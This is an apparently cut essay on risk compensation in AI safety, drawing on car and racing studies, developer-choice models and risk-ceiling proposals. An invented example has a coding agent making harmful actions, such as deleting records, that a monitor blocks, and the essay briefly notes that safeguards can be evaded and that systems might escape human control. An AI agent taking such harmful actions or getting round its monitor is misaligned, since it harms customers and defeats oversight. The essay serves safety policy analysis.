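# Designing AI safety measures and commitments that are not offset by riskier behavior

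## How safety gains get offset

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take more risk when an activity becomes safer. A driver with better brakes may follow the car ahead more closely, and a climber with a better rope may try a harder route. In a lecture on injury prevention, James Hedlund said the theory holds that "we 'use up' the additional safety". The *offset* is the part of an expected safety gain that people use up this way. It may be slight, or it may cancel the whole gain. In principle it can exceed 100 percent, leaving people less safe than before.

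AI developers and users can respond to safety improvements in the same way. In an example with invented numbers, a company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, to write and test software. The agent would carry out 100 harmful actions a year, such as deleting a customer's records or posting a password publicly. The company adds a monitor, a program that checks each action before it takes effect and blocks those that look harmful. The monitor catches 90 percent of the harmful actions. If nothing else changes, ten a year get through, so the expected gain is 90 fewer harmful actions a year.

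But the company now trusts the agent more, and lets it change live systems and work overnight with no engineer on duty. Harmful attempts rise to 500 a year. The monitor still catches 90 percent, so 50 get through. The company expected a gain of 90 but gets 50, an offset of about 44 percent. At 1,000 attempts the gain is gone. At 1,500 attempts, 150 harmful actions get through, 50 percent more than before the monitor was installed, and the offset is about 156 percent. These figures understate the problem, because a mistake on a live system usually does more damage than one in a test copy, and a monitor that catches 90 percent of the old mistakes may well catch a smaller share of the new ones.

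### Terms

The monitor is a *safeguard*, meaning any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm at a given level of capability and use. That level matters because people change it afterwards. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. In the example, it starts as the ten actions a year that the monitor misses.

*Absolute risk* is the total probability of a stated harm over a stated period. For example, an agent might have a 2 percent chance of destroying a customer's records within a year. *Marginal risk* is the risk added relative to a baseline. If the customer would otherwise have bought a rival's agent with a 1.5 percent chance of the same accident, the marginal risk is half a percentage point. Both figures are correct, but a manager who looks only at the marginal risk will find the product much easier to approve.

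A *frontier AI developer* ("developer" from here on) is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its *safety framework* is its published policy on which dangers it tests for and which safeguards it then requires. A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. For example, if tests show that a model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen, the framework might require filters on biology questions and better protection of the model's files against theft.

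### Peltzman's study of car safety rules

The idea that drivers offset safety gains with riskier behavior predates the study that made it famous. Jackson (1991), in *A Simulated Driving Test of Wilde's Risk Homeostasis Theory*, traces it to a 1938 footnote in which Gibson and Crooks argued that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer except in emergencies, because drivers would learn the new stopping distance and keep the same relative margin. In 1949 Smeed accepted that better roads encourage faster driving, but saw no reason why the extra accidents should exactly cancel the ones avoided. Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, credits Lave and Weber with first setting out the economic version in 1970.

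Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, tested the idea in "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation" (1975). US federal rules that took effect in 1968 required seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would have been 20 percent higher without such devices, so the devices should have cut deaths by about 17 percent. Those studies assumed that people would keep driving as before. Peltzman supposed instead that drivers trade safety against what he called "driving intensity" (quoted in LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*), accepting a higher chance of dying in exchange for more speed and thrills.

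To estimate how many people would have died without the rules, Peltzman fitted a statistical model to the years up to 1965, according to Jackson. The model related deaths per vehicle mile to the cost of an accident, income, alcohol consumption, vehicle speed, the proportion of young drivers and a time trend. He then compared its projections for later years with the actual death rates. If the engineers had been right, the actual rate should have dropped well below the projection. Through 1971 the two never differed by more than 2.4 percent, and in 1972 the projection was 4.7 percent *lower* than the actual rate. Vehicle occupants died less often than projected, and people outside the vehicles died more often. Peltzman concluded that the offsets were "virtually complete" and that regulation "has not decreased highway deaths", though he also noted in his abstract that his cross-sectional data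 did not show the shift of deaths from occupants to pedestrians.

Critics mostly attacked Peltzman's projection. Joksch and Peltzman (1976) debated it in a single journal issue, in *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*. Joksch reconstructed the equations and found them too unstable to support any prediction. He also objected that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important factors. Jackson considers the arbitrary choice a minor fault, since a forecast needs only reliable predictors, not a theory of why they work. The instability is a more serious problem. Income, speed and accident costs all trended over time, so a regression can hardly separate their effects, and small changes to the model can greatly alter a projection beyond the fitted years. Peltzman also had no comparison group of drivers unaffected by the rules. Lindgren and Stuart later applied nearly the same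 method to Sweden and found that the safety measures there had worked.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, argued that data Peltzman had not considered did not support his theory of driver behavior and showed that the safety standards reduced deaths. Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, used records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978 and found substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile in regulated cars, along with somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians. He estimated that the standards saved about 37,000 lives over the four years.

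Robertson estimated that the standards saved the lives of 26,500 occupants and 10,600 people outside the car. It is hard to see why padded dashboards and seat belts would save pedestrians, and Jackson takes this result as a sign that Robertson's model captured the effect of something other than the devices. Orr pointed out in 1984 that Robertson had included trucks, to which the standards did not apply. Using cars alone, Orr estimated that the standards saved between 700 and 5,900 occupants. For people outside the car, his estimates ranged from 5,400 fewer deaths to 3,600 more.

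Two other analyses from 1984 fall between the extremes, though closer to Robertson. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, showed that Peltzman's result changes under reasonable alterations to his model, and estimated that the standards saved tens of thousands of lives in the 1970s. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting behavior, but the direct engineering benefit appeared to "swamp" it. Peltzman accepted criticisms of how he had used the data, according to Randall Kroszner, an economist at Peltzman's university, in Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*. Kroszner concludes that seat belts saved lives but that more reckless driving reduced the benefit.

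*Partial offset* is therefore the reasonable reading of the car evidence, and evidence from other fields mostly points the same way. *Give PrEP a chance*, a 2019 paper on HIV-prevention drugs, calls Peltzman's results "proven to be erroneous". That is fair to his claim that the rules saved nobody, but too harsh on his idea that drivers take more risks when cars are safer. The exact size of the offset is less certain. In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) argue that most road-safety research still cannot separate what a device does from how drivers respond to it. Much of that research relies on police crash reports, which leave out trips on which a device or a careful driver prevented a crash. They warn that flawed methods tend to inflate the estimated benefit of safety technology. The same flaw may partly explain low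 estimates of the offset.

Peltzman also asked a narrower question than people often assume. David Henderson, who attended the workshop where Peltzman first presented the results, notes in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* that Peltzman was checking whether the law had met its goal of fewer deaths and injuries, not weighing its costs against its benefits. Drivers who trade some safety for speed have not simply wasted it, because they value the shorter journey. But pedestrians gain none of the time saved, and Peltzman's time-series figures indicate that the trade harmed them. The same problem arises with AI when a developer or its customers gain from a faster, freer agent that puts someone else's records at risk.

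### Four ways to lose an AI safety gain

**A stronger model.** Suppose the developer has a more capable agent that it considers too dangerous to release, and it releases that agent once the monitor works. The stronger agent can do more damage with each harmful action, and it may be better at getting such actions past the monitor. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings of answers to make a model more reliable, may already have made some developers comfortable releasing models they would otherwise have kept back, though it is hard to tell how often. Some of this is deliberate policy. When a safety framework permits a more dangerous model on condition of stronger safeguards, each new safeguard brings the next release closer. If the developer would have released the stronger model anyway, none of the monitor's benefit is offset in this way.

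**Wider use or permissions.** People let the same model do more, as in the running example. The developer may sell the agent to hospitals as well as software firms, or a customer may connect it to its payroll system. Each step can look small and sensible to the person taking it, particularly if they see the monitor's catch rate but not the number of attempts.

**People take less care.** An engineer who used to read every proposed action before approving it starts to skim, and after a quiet month approves whole batches unread. This offset most resembles the behavior of Peltzman's drivers, because nobody decides on it in a meeting or writes it down. In the same Econlib post, Henderson describes the reverse case. His young daughter wanted to unbuckle her seat belt to fetch a book from the back of the car, so he slowed from about 65 or 70 miles an hour to 55 and watched the road more closely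 until she had it. Careless review adds a further risk when the safeguard is an AI monitor, because the actions that get through are the ones the monitor did not flag as harmful, and they now reach a person who no longer checks them.

**Cuts to other safety work.** The company decides that the monitor has dealt with the problem, so it disbands the team that tested its agent for weaknesses by attacking it, or it stops making nightly backups. Economists call this *crowding out*. The agent is no more capable than before and does the same work, but it has less protection around it. In risk compensation proper, by contrast, people take on more danger by using a stronger model, using it more widely or watching it less closely. Work done outside the company can also cause crowding out, if a developer spends less on its own safety research because universities and charities are doing more.

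Taking less care and cutting safety work are sometimes hard to tell apart. An engineer who skims the approvals is taking less care, and a manager who abolishes the engineer's job is cutting safety work, but the agent's actions go unread in both cases. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Limiting the agent's permissions will not stop the company from dropping its backups, and a rule that protects the backups will not stop the company from releasing a stronger agent.

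### The design question

A
 safety rule or commitment should therefore be judged by whether it leaves people safer after everyone has adjusted to it, which is a harder test than whether the safeguard works. A rule that the monitor must catch 90 percent of harmful actions is met in every version of the example, including the one in which 150 get through. A rule that no more than 20 may get through in a year, whatever the agent's permissions, is broken in every version where the company widened them. The 1968 car standards were like the first rule. They specified the car's equipment but left the driving to a separate person who was hard to supervise. An AI developer often both builds the system and decides how widely to run it, so a rule for the developer can cover both decisions, at least until customers make their own.

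These offsets are not a reason to do without safeguards. In the example with 500 attempts, the company got 44 percent less harm reduction than it expected from the monitor, but harm still fell by half. Removing the monitor would not restore the starting point unless someone also withdrew the agent's new permissions. With those permissions still in place, all 500 harmful actions would get through.

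## Estimating beforehand how much of a gain will be lost

Before installing a safeguard, a company can calculate how strong a response would cancel the gain. Suppose the safeguard stops a share r of the harm, and people respond by taking on m times as much danger as before. The response then offsets a share (m − 1)(1 − r)/r of the expected gain. For the coding agent's monitor, r was 0.9 and m was 5, which gives the 44 percent offset. The whole gain is lost once m reaches 1/(1 − r), which is 10 for that monitor but only 2 for a monitor that catches half of the harmful actions.

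There is no standard value for m because it depends on what the developer was holding back and why. Estimating it therefore requires some account of how developers choose their risks. Economists have built simple models of that choice, and motor racing provides unusually clean measurements of a comparable choice.

### One developer choosing its own risk

The economist Philip Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, modeled a single developer whose AI system either works safely or causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. S is the amount of safety work. C, for capability, covers both how powerful the system is and how widely the developer deploys it. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S), where e is the constant 2.718. Survival is certain when C is zero, more capability makes it less likely, and more safety work makes it more likely. If the system proves safe, the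 developer gets a benefit of C + k, where k is the value it puts on life without the system, on a scale that counts the catastrophe as zero. The developer takes S as given and picks the C that maximizes

e^(−C/S) · (C + k)

Raising C by a small amount adds to the benefit, but the developer enjoys the addition only if everyone survives, so it is worth e^(−C/S) per unit. The same step makes survival less likely, which costs (1/S) · e^(−C/S) · (C + k) per unit. The developer stops where the gain equals the cost. Dividing both by e^(−C/S) leaves (C + k)/S = 1, so

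C = S − k

If S is smaller than k, the developer does best with C = 0 and releases nothing dangerous. Otherwise, putting C = S − k back into the survival formula gives

chance of survival = e^(−(1 − k/S))

When k = 1 and S = 2, the developer picks C = 1 and the chance of survival is 61 percent. If safety work doubled to S = 4 and C stayed at 1, survival would rise to 78 percent. But the developer responds by picking C = 3, and survival falls to 47 percent. Instead of rising by 17 percentage points, survival drops by 13, an offset of about 178 percent.

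Raising C makes sense by the developer's own measure. Its expected benefit, survival times C + k, was 1.21 before the extra safety work. With that work, it would have been 1.56 if C had not changed, and it is 1.89 at C = 3. The developer gains by taking most of the improvement as capability, and anyone who cares only about survival loses.

Whether the offset exceeds 100 percent depends on k. If k is zero, the developer thinks life without the system is as bad as the catastrophe. It then sets C equal to S, and survival stays at 37 percent however much safety work anyone does. If k is negative, the developer thinks life without the system is worse than the catastrophe, and safety work helps a little. With k at −1, doubling S from 2 to 4 raises survival from 22 percent to 29 percent, but survival would have risen to 47 percent if C had not changed. If k is positive, which Trammell considers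 the usual case, safety work lowers survival.

This is because a developer with a positive k has more to lose, which held it back when the system was dangerous. At S = 1 it deploys nothing and everyone survives, but further safety work leads it to start deploying. Trammell compares this to aircraft. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes.

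He also describes safety work as a price cut. In his formula, doubling S lets the developer have twice the capability at the same chance of survival, which is like halving the price of capability. A government that pays for better carrot farming should expect people to eat more carrots, but whether they also eat more potatoes depends on how they feel about the two vegetables. Similarly, safety work of this kind should lead the developer to choose more capability, but whether it also chooses a higher chance of survival depends on how it values the two.

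One commenter questioned the survival formula because some useful AI systems pose no threat of catastrophe, yet e^(−C/S) starts falling as soon as C rises above zero. Trammell answered with a formula that is almost flat near zero, 1 − C²/S. With k at zero, survival again stays the same whatever the value of S, this time at two-thirds. With k at 1, the same method gives 85 percent survival at S = 2 and 81 percent at S = 4, so raising S still lowers survival, but by much less than before. The direction of the result therefore seems more robust than its size, and the 178 percent figure is an illustration of what can happen rather than a forecast.

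### When the offset is large and when it is small

The model so far lets capability rise without limit, which Trammell thinks is unrealistic. More capability costs money, and at some point a stronger or more widely used system brings the developer no further benefit. The table shows what happens to survival with k = 1 if capability above 3 adds no benefit.

| Safety work (S) | Survival if C stays at 1 | Survival if C has no limit | Survival if C above 3 is useless |
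|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 100% (C = 0) | 100% (C = 0) |
| 2 | 61% | 61% (C = 1) | 61% (C = 1) |
| 4 | 78% | 47% (C = 3) | 47% (C = 3) |
| 6 | 85% | 43% (C = 5) | 61% (C = 3) |
| 12 | 92% | 40% (C = 11) | 78% (C = 3) |

In the last column survival falls and then recovers. Once the developer has all the capability it can use, further safety work no longer leads it to add more, so the whole benefit goes to survival. But survival gets back to 61 percent only at S = 6, three times the original safety work of S = 2. Trammell thinks aviation followed this U-shaped path. Early safety improvements led people to start flying, and later ones made each flight much safer, because flying a modern airliner recklessly would save its passengers only a few minutes and a little money.

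It is useful to ask how far a developer's fears are keeping it below the capability it would choose if safety were no concern. Trammell uses heroin as an example in which this gap is wide. Heroin kills fewer people than alcohol partly because its danger keeps most people away from it. He argues that if heroin were made exactly as safe as alcohol, more people might eventually use it than now drink, and it would kill more people than alcohol does.

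Another commenter doubted that AI developers show any "meaningful restraint". If companies are already going as fast as they can, safeguards can't make them less cautious, and safety work is simply good. The commenter added that much technical safety work helps people agree on how large the risks are, which makes the most optimistic company less likely to press ahead alone. The work could therefore be valuable even if risk compensation is strong. Trammell largely agreed about the present, but he expected developers to show more restraint once they could build systems that promised enormous benefits at a serious risk of disaster.

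That exchange took place in 2024. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training over safety problems and OpenAI withheld a model from release, so the claim that nobody holds back no longer fits the most capable systems. A few weeks' pause doesn't show that developers are far below the capability they would otherwise choose, and they sell most of their products freely. The answer now probably differs from model to model. Developers have little restraint left to relax when they add a better filter to a chatbot that millions of people already use. They have much more to relax when a safeguard would clear a withheld model for release, so anyone estimating that safeguard's benefit should count the risk of the release.

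The size of the offset also depends on who acts first. Nothing offsets safety work that outsiders add after the developer has fixed C, but the developer can respond in full if the outsiders go first. Real projects fall somewhere between, because retraining a model or signing up new customers takes time, and the risk is lower until that happens. The delay also makes the offset easy to overlook. As Trammell points out, a researcher who sees no change in the month after publishing a safety paper has learned very little about its long-run effect.

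Developers also respond to the risk they believe they face, which may differ from the real risk. Suppose a developer always thinks its systems have had twice as much safety work as they really have. With k = 1 it picks C = 2S − 1, and survival is 22 percent at S = 2 and 17 percent at S = 4. The developer runs far more risk than it realizes, and extra safety work still lowers survival, as before. A safeguard that makes the developer more overconfident does more damage. If S stays at 2 but a worthless safeguard convinces the developer that it is 4, the developer moves to C = 3 and survival drops from 61 percent to 22 percent. A developer that underrates a working safeguard keeps more of the gain.

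Trammell concludes that people choosing what safety work to do should, other things being equal, prefer measures that developers will be slow to exploit, and measures that make a medium-capability system safer without doing the same for the strong one that the developer is afraid to release. He qualifies the second recommendation because, if few people are working on the strongest systems, a new project there is less likely to displace someone else's safety work, and that may matter more.

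### Adding rivals

Trammell models a developer with no competitors. A 2022 working paper by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe models several competing companies, and Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds tools for studying AI competition, has made a web app for exploring that model. Each company faces a *safety-performance tradeoff*, in which the maximum level of safety it can reach falls as its system's performance rises. A breakthrough in safety research that every company learns about raises that maximum at every level of performance, so a company that kept its performance the same would have a safer system. But the company can also use the breakthrough to build a riskier, stronger system and beat its rivals, who can do the same.

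A shared breakthrough can leave the risk unchanged if the companies start well short of what Modeling Cooperation calls the *performance boundary*, the level beyond which better performance is too expensive to pursue. Companies stop short of the boundary because they worry about safety. When safety becomes cheaper, they move toward the boundary, and competition can push them far enough to cancel the gain. In the app's example, small advances don't improve total safety until safety is cheap enough for the companies to reach the boundary. After that, each advance lowers the risk.

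Oddly, this means safety research is most dependable when companies care little about safety, because they are already at the boundary. Somewhat cautious companies may offset the gain by taking more risk. The 2024 commenter made the same point in another form, and it is a reason to be careful with small safety improvements at the companies that look most responsible.

Modeling Cooperation found that even in a race, a safety technique can reduce risk if it does not keep working as performance rises, because a company can use it on its current system but can't carry the benefit over to a stronger one. This agrees with Trammell's advice about medium-capability systems. Risk can also fall if only the leader's safety improves, or if a laggard gets help when the leader is already at the boundary.

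The two models differ on how much of a gain can be lost. With a positive k and plenty of unused capability, Trammell expects an offset above 100 percent. Modeling Cooperation treats that outcome as an edge case, because in the race model it requires a technique that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for who wins. But the race model leaves out that safer technology may encourage researchers to push the boundary itself outward, which would add some offset even among companies already at the boundary. I would not trust either model for a percentage. In both models, the thing to look for is unused capability that the developer wants but is afraid of.

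Cheaper computing power raises a similar problem. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models companies that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. The *safety tax*, θ (theta), is the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises 1 percent, unless the company spends more on safety to make up for it. α is how quickly safety improves with computing power, and β is how quickly performance does. When the companies are identical, a lower price for computing power makes disaster more likely if θ is above α/β and less likely if θ is below it.

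In Jensen and colleagues' main example, safety and performance both grow with the square root of the computing power a company spends on them, so the threshold is θ = 1. If θ is 2, a company that doubles both budgets cuts its odds of avoiding a disaster by 29 percent. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling improves the odds by 19 percent. They computed these equilibria numerically for chosen parameter values, and nobody knows the real θ for advanced AI. Still, it seems that a government that gives developers cheap computing power for safety research has to make sure they use it for that, because the same chips can train a stronger model.

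### Offsets that people have measured

Peltzman had to infer drivers' behavior from national statistics. Sobel and Nesbit's *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007) instead used records from NASCAR, the main American stock-car racing organization. The records ran from 1972 to 1993, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). Sobel said in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) that they could watch the same drivers, on the same tracks and in the same weather, respond to safer cars. A 10 percent improvement in car safety led to about 2 percent more reckless driving, and total injuries still fell.

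If a 10 percent safer car means a 10 percent lower chance of injury in each crash, and 2 percent more recklessness means 2 percent more crashes, then r is 0.1, m is 1.02 and the offset is 18 percent. Sobel and Nesbit also followed five drivers with long careers, including Richard Petty, so that people who entered only a few races wouldn't distort the result. These drivers had more accidents as the cars got safer.

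Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a NASCAR rule that made drivers wear a restraint to stop the head from snapping forward in a crash. According to a passage that Econlib quotes from the study, serious driver injuries almost disappeared, but accidents per race went up. The offset for drivers was therefore small. Pope and Tollison also found more risk to spectators and pit crews, who gained nothing from the rule because the restraint didn't protect them.

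Their result needs some caution, because the head restraint wasn't the only thing NASCAR changed after its star Dale Earnhardt died in a 2001 crash. ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* (2006) reported that it also cushioned the track walls and strengthened the seats. In the five years after the crash, accidents rose, but injuries fell and no driver died in competition. It's hard to say how much of the rise in accidents or the fall in injuries was due to the head restraint.

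Some of the extra risk came from a change in the rules. In ABC News' *The New NASCAR*, the organization's spokesman, Ramsey Poston, announced looser driving rules and said drivers could be "more aggressive, and that's a result of the safety efforts". An estimate of how drivers react to a safer car would have missed this, because NASCAR itself decided to use the safety gain to allow riskier driving. AI developers are in a similar position when they write both the safety rules and the release plans.

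The estimated offset is much higher in Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that the safety changes of 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, an offset of about 100 percent. Drivers responded more strongly to changes in their chance of dying in a crash than to changes in their chance of crashing. If AI developers respond the same way, measures that make accidents less damaging, such as backups, might lose more of their benefit than measures that prevent accidents. This is a guess based on one sport, but checking it would take little work.

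Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) used data on individual drivers on ordinary roads and found that airbags and anti-lock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They concluded that drivers trade the added safety for quicker trips. This suggests another full offset, though the devices may have had an effect too small to detect. Safety-conscious drivers were also more likely to have the devices, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the equipment from that of the drivers' own caution. Traynor (1993), in *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited*, used individual accident reports and estimated that safer conditions increase both inattentive and aggressive driving. Of the two, inattentive driving is more like the behavior of the engineer who stops reading the approvals.

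Other studies have found little or no risk compensation. Trammell doesn't think they refute the idea, partly because drivers may need years to notice that their cars are safer. He thinks offsets are usually partial, but that racing drivers compensate more than ordinary drivers, and ordinary drivers more than airlines, because a little more speed can win a race but is worth almost nothing to an airline. By that reasoning, a developer in a close race would compensate more like a racing driver than like an airline. The comparison is imperfect because a racing driver risks his own life, while a developer mostly risks other people's. A developer that doesn't mind harming others was never being cautious for their sake, so it has less caution to relax when a safeguard is added.

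The racing figures range from 18 percent to about 100 percent. I would treat 18 percent as optimistic for a safeguard that lets a developer release a model it wants to release, and as a reasonable starting guess for a safeguard on a product already in wide use.

### A checklist for a proposed safeguard

1. **How large a response would cancel it?** Work out 1/(1 − r), using a catch rate from the harder tasks the system would take on afterwards. Count more severe accidents as well as more frequent ones.
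2. **What is waiting for it?** List the models, customers and permissions that the developer is holding back because of this danger. If a finished model is on the list, add its risk to the estimate.
3. **Does it work equally well on a stronger system?** If so, the developer can carry the benefit into its next model, and the offset is likely to be larger.
4. **Will rivals get it too?** A shared safeguard may leave the risk unchanged if the companies are cautious enough to have room to speed up.
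5. **How soon could people respond?** Customers can widen an agent's permissions in an afternoon, while training a new model takes much longer.
6. **Does the developer think it works better than it does?** Compare the catch rate in the release plan with the rate that independent testers find.
7. **Who gets hurt if people take more risk?** Estimate the effect on outsiders separately, because an average can hide the pit crew.

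## Setting an absolute ceiling on risk

A rule for an AI developer can require particular safeguards, such as a monitor that catches 90 percent of an agent's harmful actions. It can require that a system add little risk relative to a baseline, such as a rival's product. Or it can set a *risk ceiling*, a limit on absolute risk that applies whatever safeguards the developer has in place. These rules may give the same protection when a system launches but very different protection once people use it more.

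In the coding agent example, suppose a rival sells a slightly safer agent. Both companies keep widening their agents' permissions, so both agents attempt more harmful actions each year. The table shows when the first company breaks each of three rules.

| Harmful attempts a year | Get through | Get through with the rival's agent | Rule: monitor catches 90% | Rule: at most 10 more than the rival | Rule: at most 20 in total |
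|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5 | Met | Met | Met |
| 500 | 50 | 45 | Met | Met | Broken |
| 1,500 | 150 | 145 | Met | Met | Broken |

The comparison with the rival is no more help than the 90 percent rule, because the rival's risk has grown just as fast.

Real safeguard rules are usually better than the one in the table, because they become stricter as models become more capable. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that the Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, a level that requires stronger safeguards. But a capability threshold doesn't require stronger safeguards when ten times as many people use the same model. OpenAI considers access too. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes reviews, at each stage from training to release, of whether the protections are sufficient for the model's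 "capabilities and access". OpenAI decides for itself what counts as sufficient, whereas a ceiling would define it with a number.

### How to write a ceiling

A ceiling has to specify a harm, a maximum probability, a period and who it applies to. For example, a company might have to keep the chance that its models cause an accident killing at least 1,000 people below 1 in 100,000 a year. If any of these parts is worded carelessly, the company can take more risk without exceeding the ceiling.

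*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews the limits that other industries use. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. To set that figure, regulators started from a record of about one serious accident per million flight-hours and attributed a tenth of those accidents to failures of aircraft systems, which gave a target of one in ten million for all such failures together. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the target equally among them. An aircraft with 200 possible catastrophic failures could therefore meet the limit for each one and still exceed the overall target.

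The aviation limit also applies per hour, so the number of crashes it allows grows with the number of hours flown. At 10 million flight-hours a year, it allows a given failure about once a century, and at 100 million, about once a decade. Passengers may not mind, because each hour in the air is as safe as before. A per-use limit suits AI less well when the harm falls on people who never used the system, such as those at risk from an engineered disease, because their risk depends on the yearly total across all uses.

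The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals instead limit risk relative to other risks. For someone living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents, a limit of roughly 1 in 2 million a year. A matching goal limits cancer deaths from nuclear plants to 0.1 percent of cancer deaths from other causes. Reactor operators can't loosen these limits by running worse reactors, because the baselines exclude deaths caused by reactors. According to Koessler and colleagues, the commission uses the goals mainly to judge whether the industry needs new general requirements, so they affect individual plants only indirectly.

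A single ceiling on several dangers lets people offset a safety gain on one by taking more risk on another. For US rocket launches, regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000, which is about the sum of the three. A launch company that eliminates the toxic gas can now accept more risk from debris than the old limit allowed. If AI rules put cyberattacks and biological weapons under a single ceiling, a developer could likewise use better biology filters to justify a more dangerous hacking tool.

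Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period might suit AI companies' business cycle, but note that someone who uses a model to make a biological weapon may need several years. A limit on harm within a year of release would miss an attack that took longer. Whoever sets the ceiling also needs to define the area and the kinds of harm it covers. The 1983 US nuclear goals covered individuals within 1 mile of a plant and the population within 50 miles, but people anywhere in the world can use an AI model to do harm. A ceiling might count attacks that criminals carry out with a model but exclude job losses the model causes.

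Existing limits are a poor guide to where to set the ceiling. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limits in a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from another industry or country. The maritime industry did a systematic cost-benefit analysis, but it estimated the benefits from company revenue, which would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery made with AI.

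### Dividing the ceiling among developers

Suppose a government limits the AI industry's total risk of causing some catastrophe to 1 percent a year, and there are five developers. If it gives each developer a limit of 1 percent, the total can reach 4.9 percent. Limits of 0.2 percent each would keep the total at about 1 percent. Even then, the risk over ten years is close to 10 percent, so the government should calculate the long-run risk before it sets the annual limit.

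Dividing the total allowed risk into equal shares is simple, but it gives a small laboratory as large a share as a company with a billion users. Shares based on current use reward whoever expanded fastest before the rule took effect. An auction would make developers pay for the risk they create, though the richest could buy most of the shares. Under any of these methods, the government would have to reserve some shares for newcomers or shrink everyone's share when one arrives.

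Each company should get a share of the risk ceiling, not each model. Otherwise a developer can double its allowance by releasing a second model, much as an aircraft designer could double theirs by adding 100 more ways to fail. The company's total should include models it uses only internally. Adding up separate risks can still understate the danger, since two systems that escape human control might make each other more dangerous.

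### What developers and regulators use now

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. The companies could define these thresholds by capability, by estimated risk or in other ways. Developers have mostly chosen capability, and Koessler and colleagues found that developers did not appear to have clear limits on how much harm they would accept and at what probability. In December 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk management, graded twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and almost every framework lacked a quantitative risk tolerance.

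Developers can test for capability thresholds, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using them together with a limit on risk. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then traces the steps by which a model could lead to harm, and works out how capable the model would have to be, with given safeguards, for the risk to exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company makes its everyday decisions by testing for it. This limits risk only if someone repeats the calculation as use grows, because a threshold that kept risk acceptable with a million users may not do so with a hundred million.

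The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, comes closer to a ceiling. Developers that sign it define *risk tiers* for each major danger, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable, after allowing a *safety margin*. The margin must account for tests that understate what a model can do, improvements after testing, and safeguards that people manage to evade. But developers choose their own tiers and margins and can define the tiers by capability alone, so they can comply without stating a probability.

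In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose minimum thresholds that would apply to every developer. For cyberattacks, they estimate *expected harm*, the average annual damage. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtract the damage that attackers would do without AI. They multiply the total by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that anyone can use over the internet, less if only approved customers can use it, and possibly more if the developer publishes the model's files for anyone to copy and modify.

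Their illustration uses a model about as capable at hacking as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access. This implies that public access would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year. Most of the inputs are the researchers' own guesses, and the $1 billion benchmark comes from a California law about single incidents, not annual totals. Still, the estimate rises with wider use, as it should if it is to serve as a ceiling. If better identity checks halve the exposure and the company then admits twice as many customers of the same kind, the estimate returns to its original level.

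Anterola and colleagues don't base any decision on the dollar figure alone. Under their lowest threshold, a developer would need stronger safeguards once its model could at least occasionally complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. They found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons. They also note that nobody could yet enforce a shared threshold. The California law penalizes developers for breaking frameworks they write themselves.

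### Clauses that let a developer follow a weaker rival

Some frameworks explicitly allow a developer to lower its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the thirteen frameworks that organizations had published by October 2025. They found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

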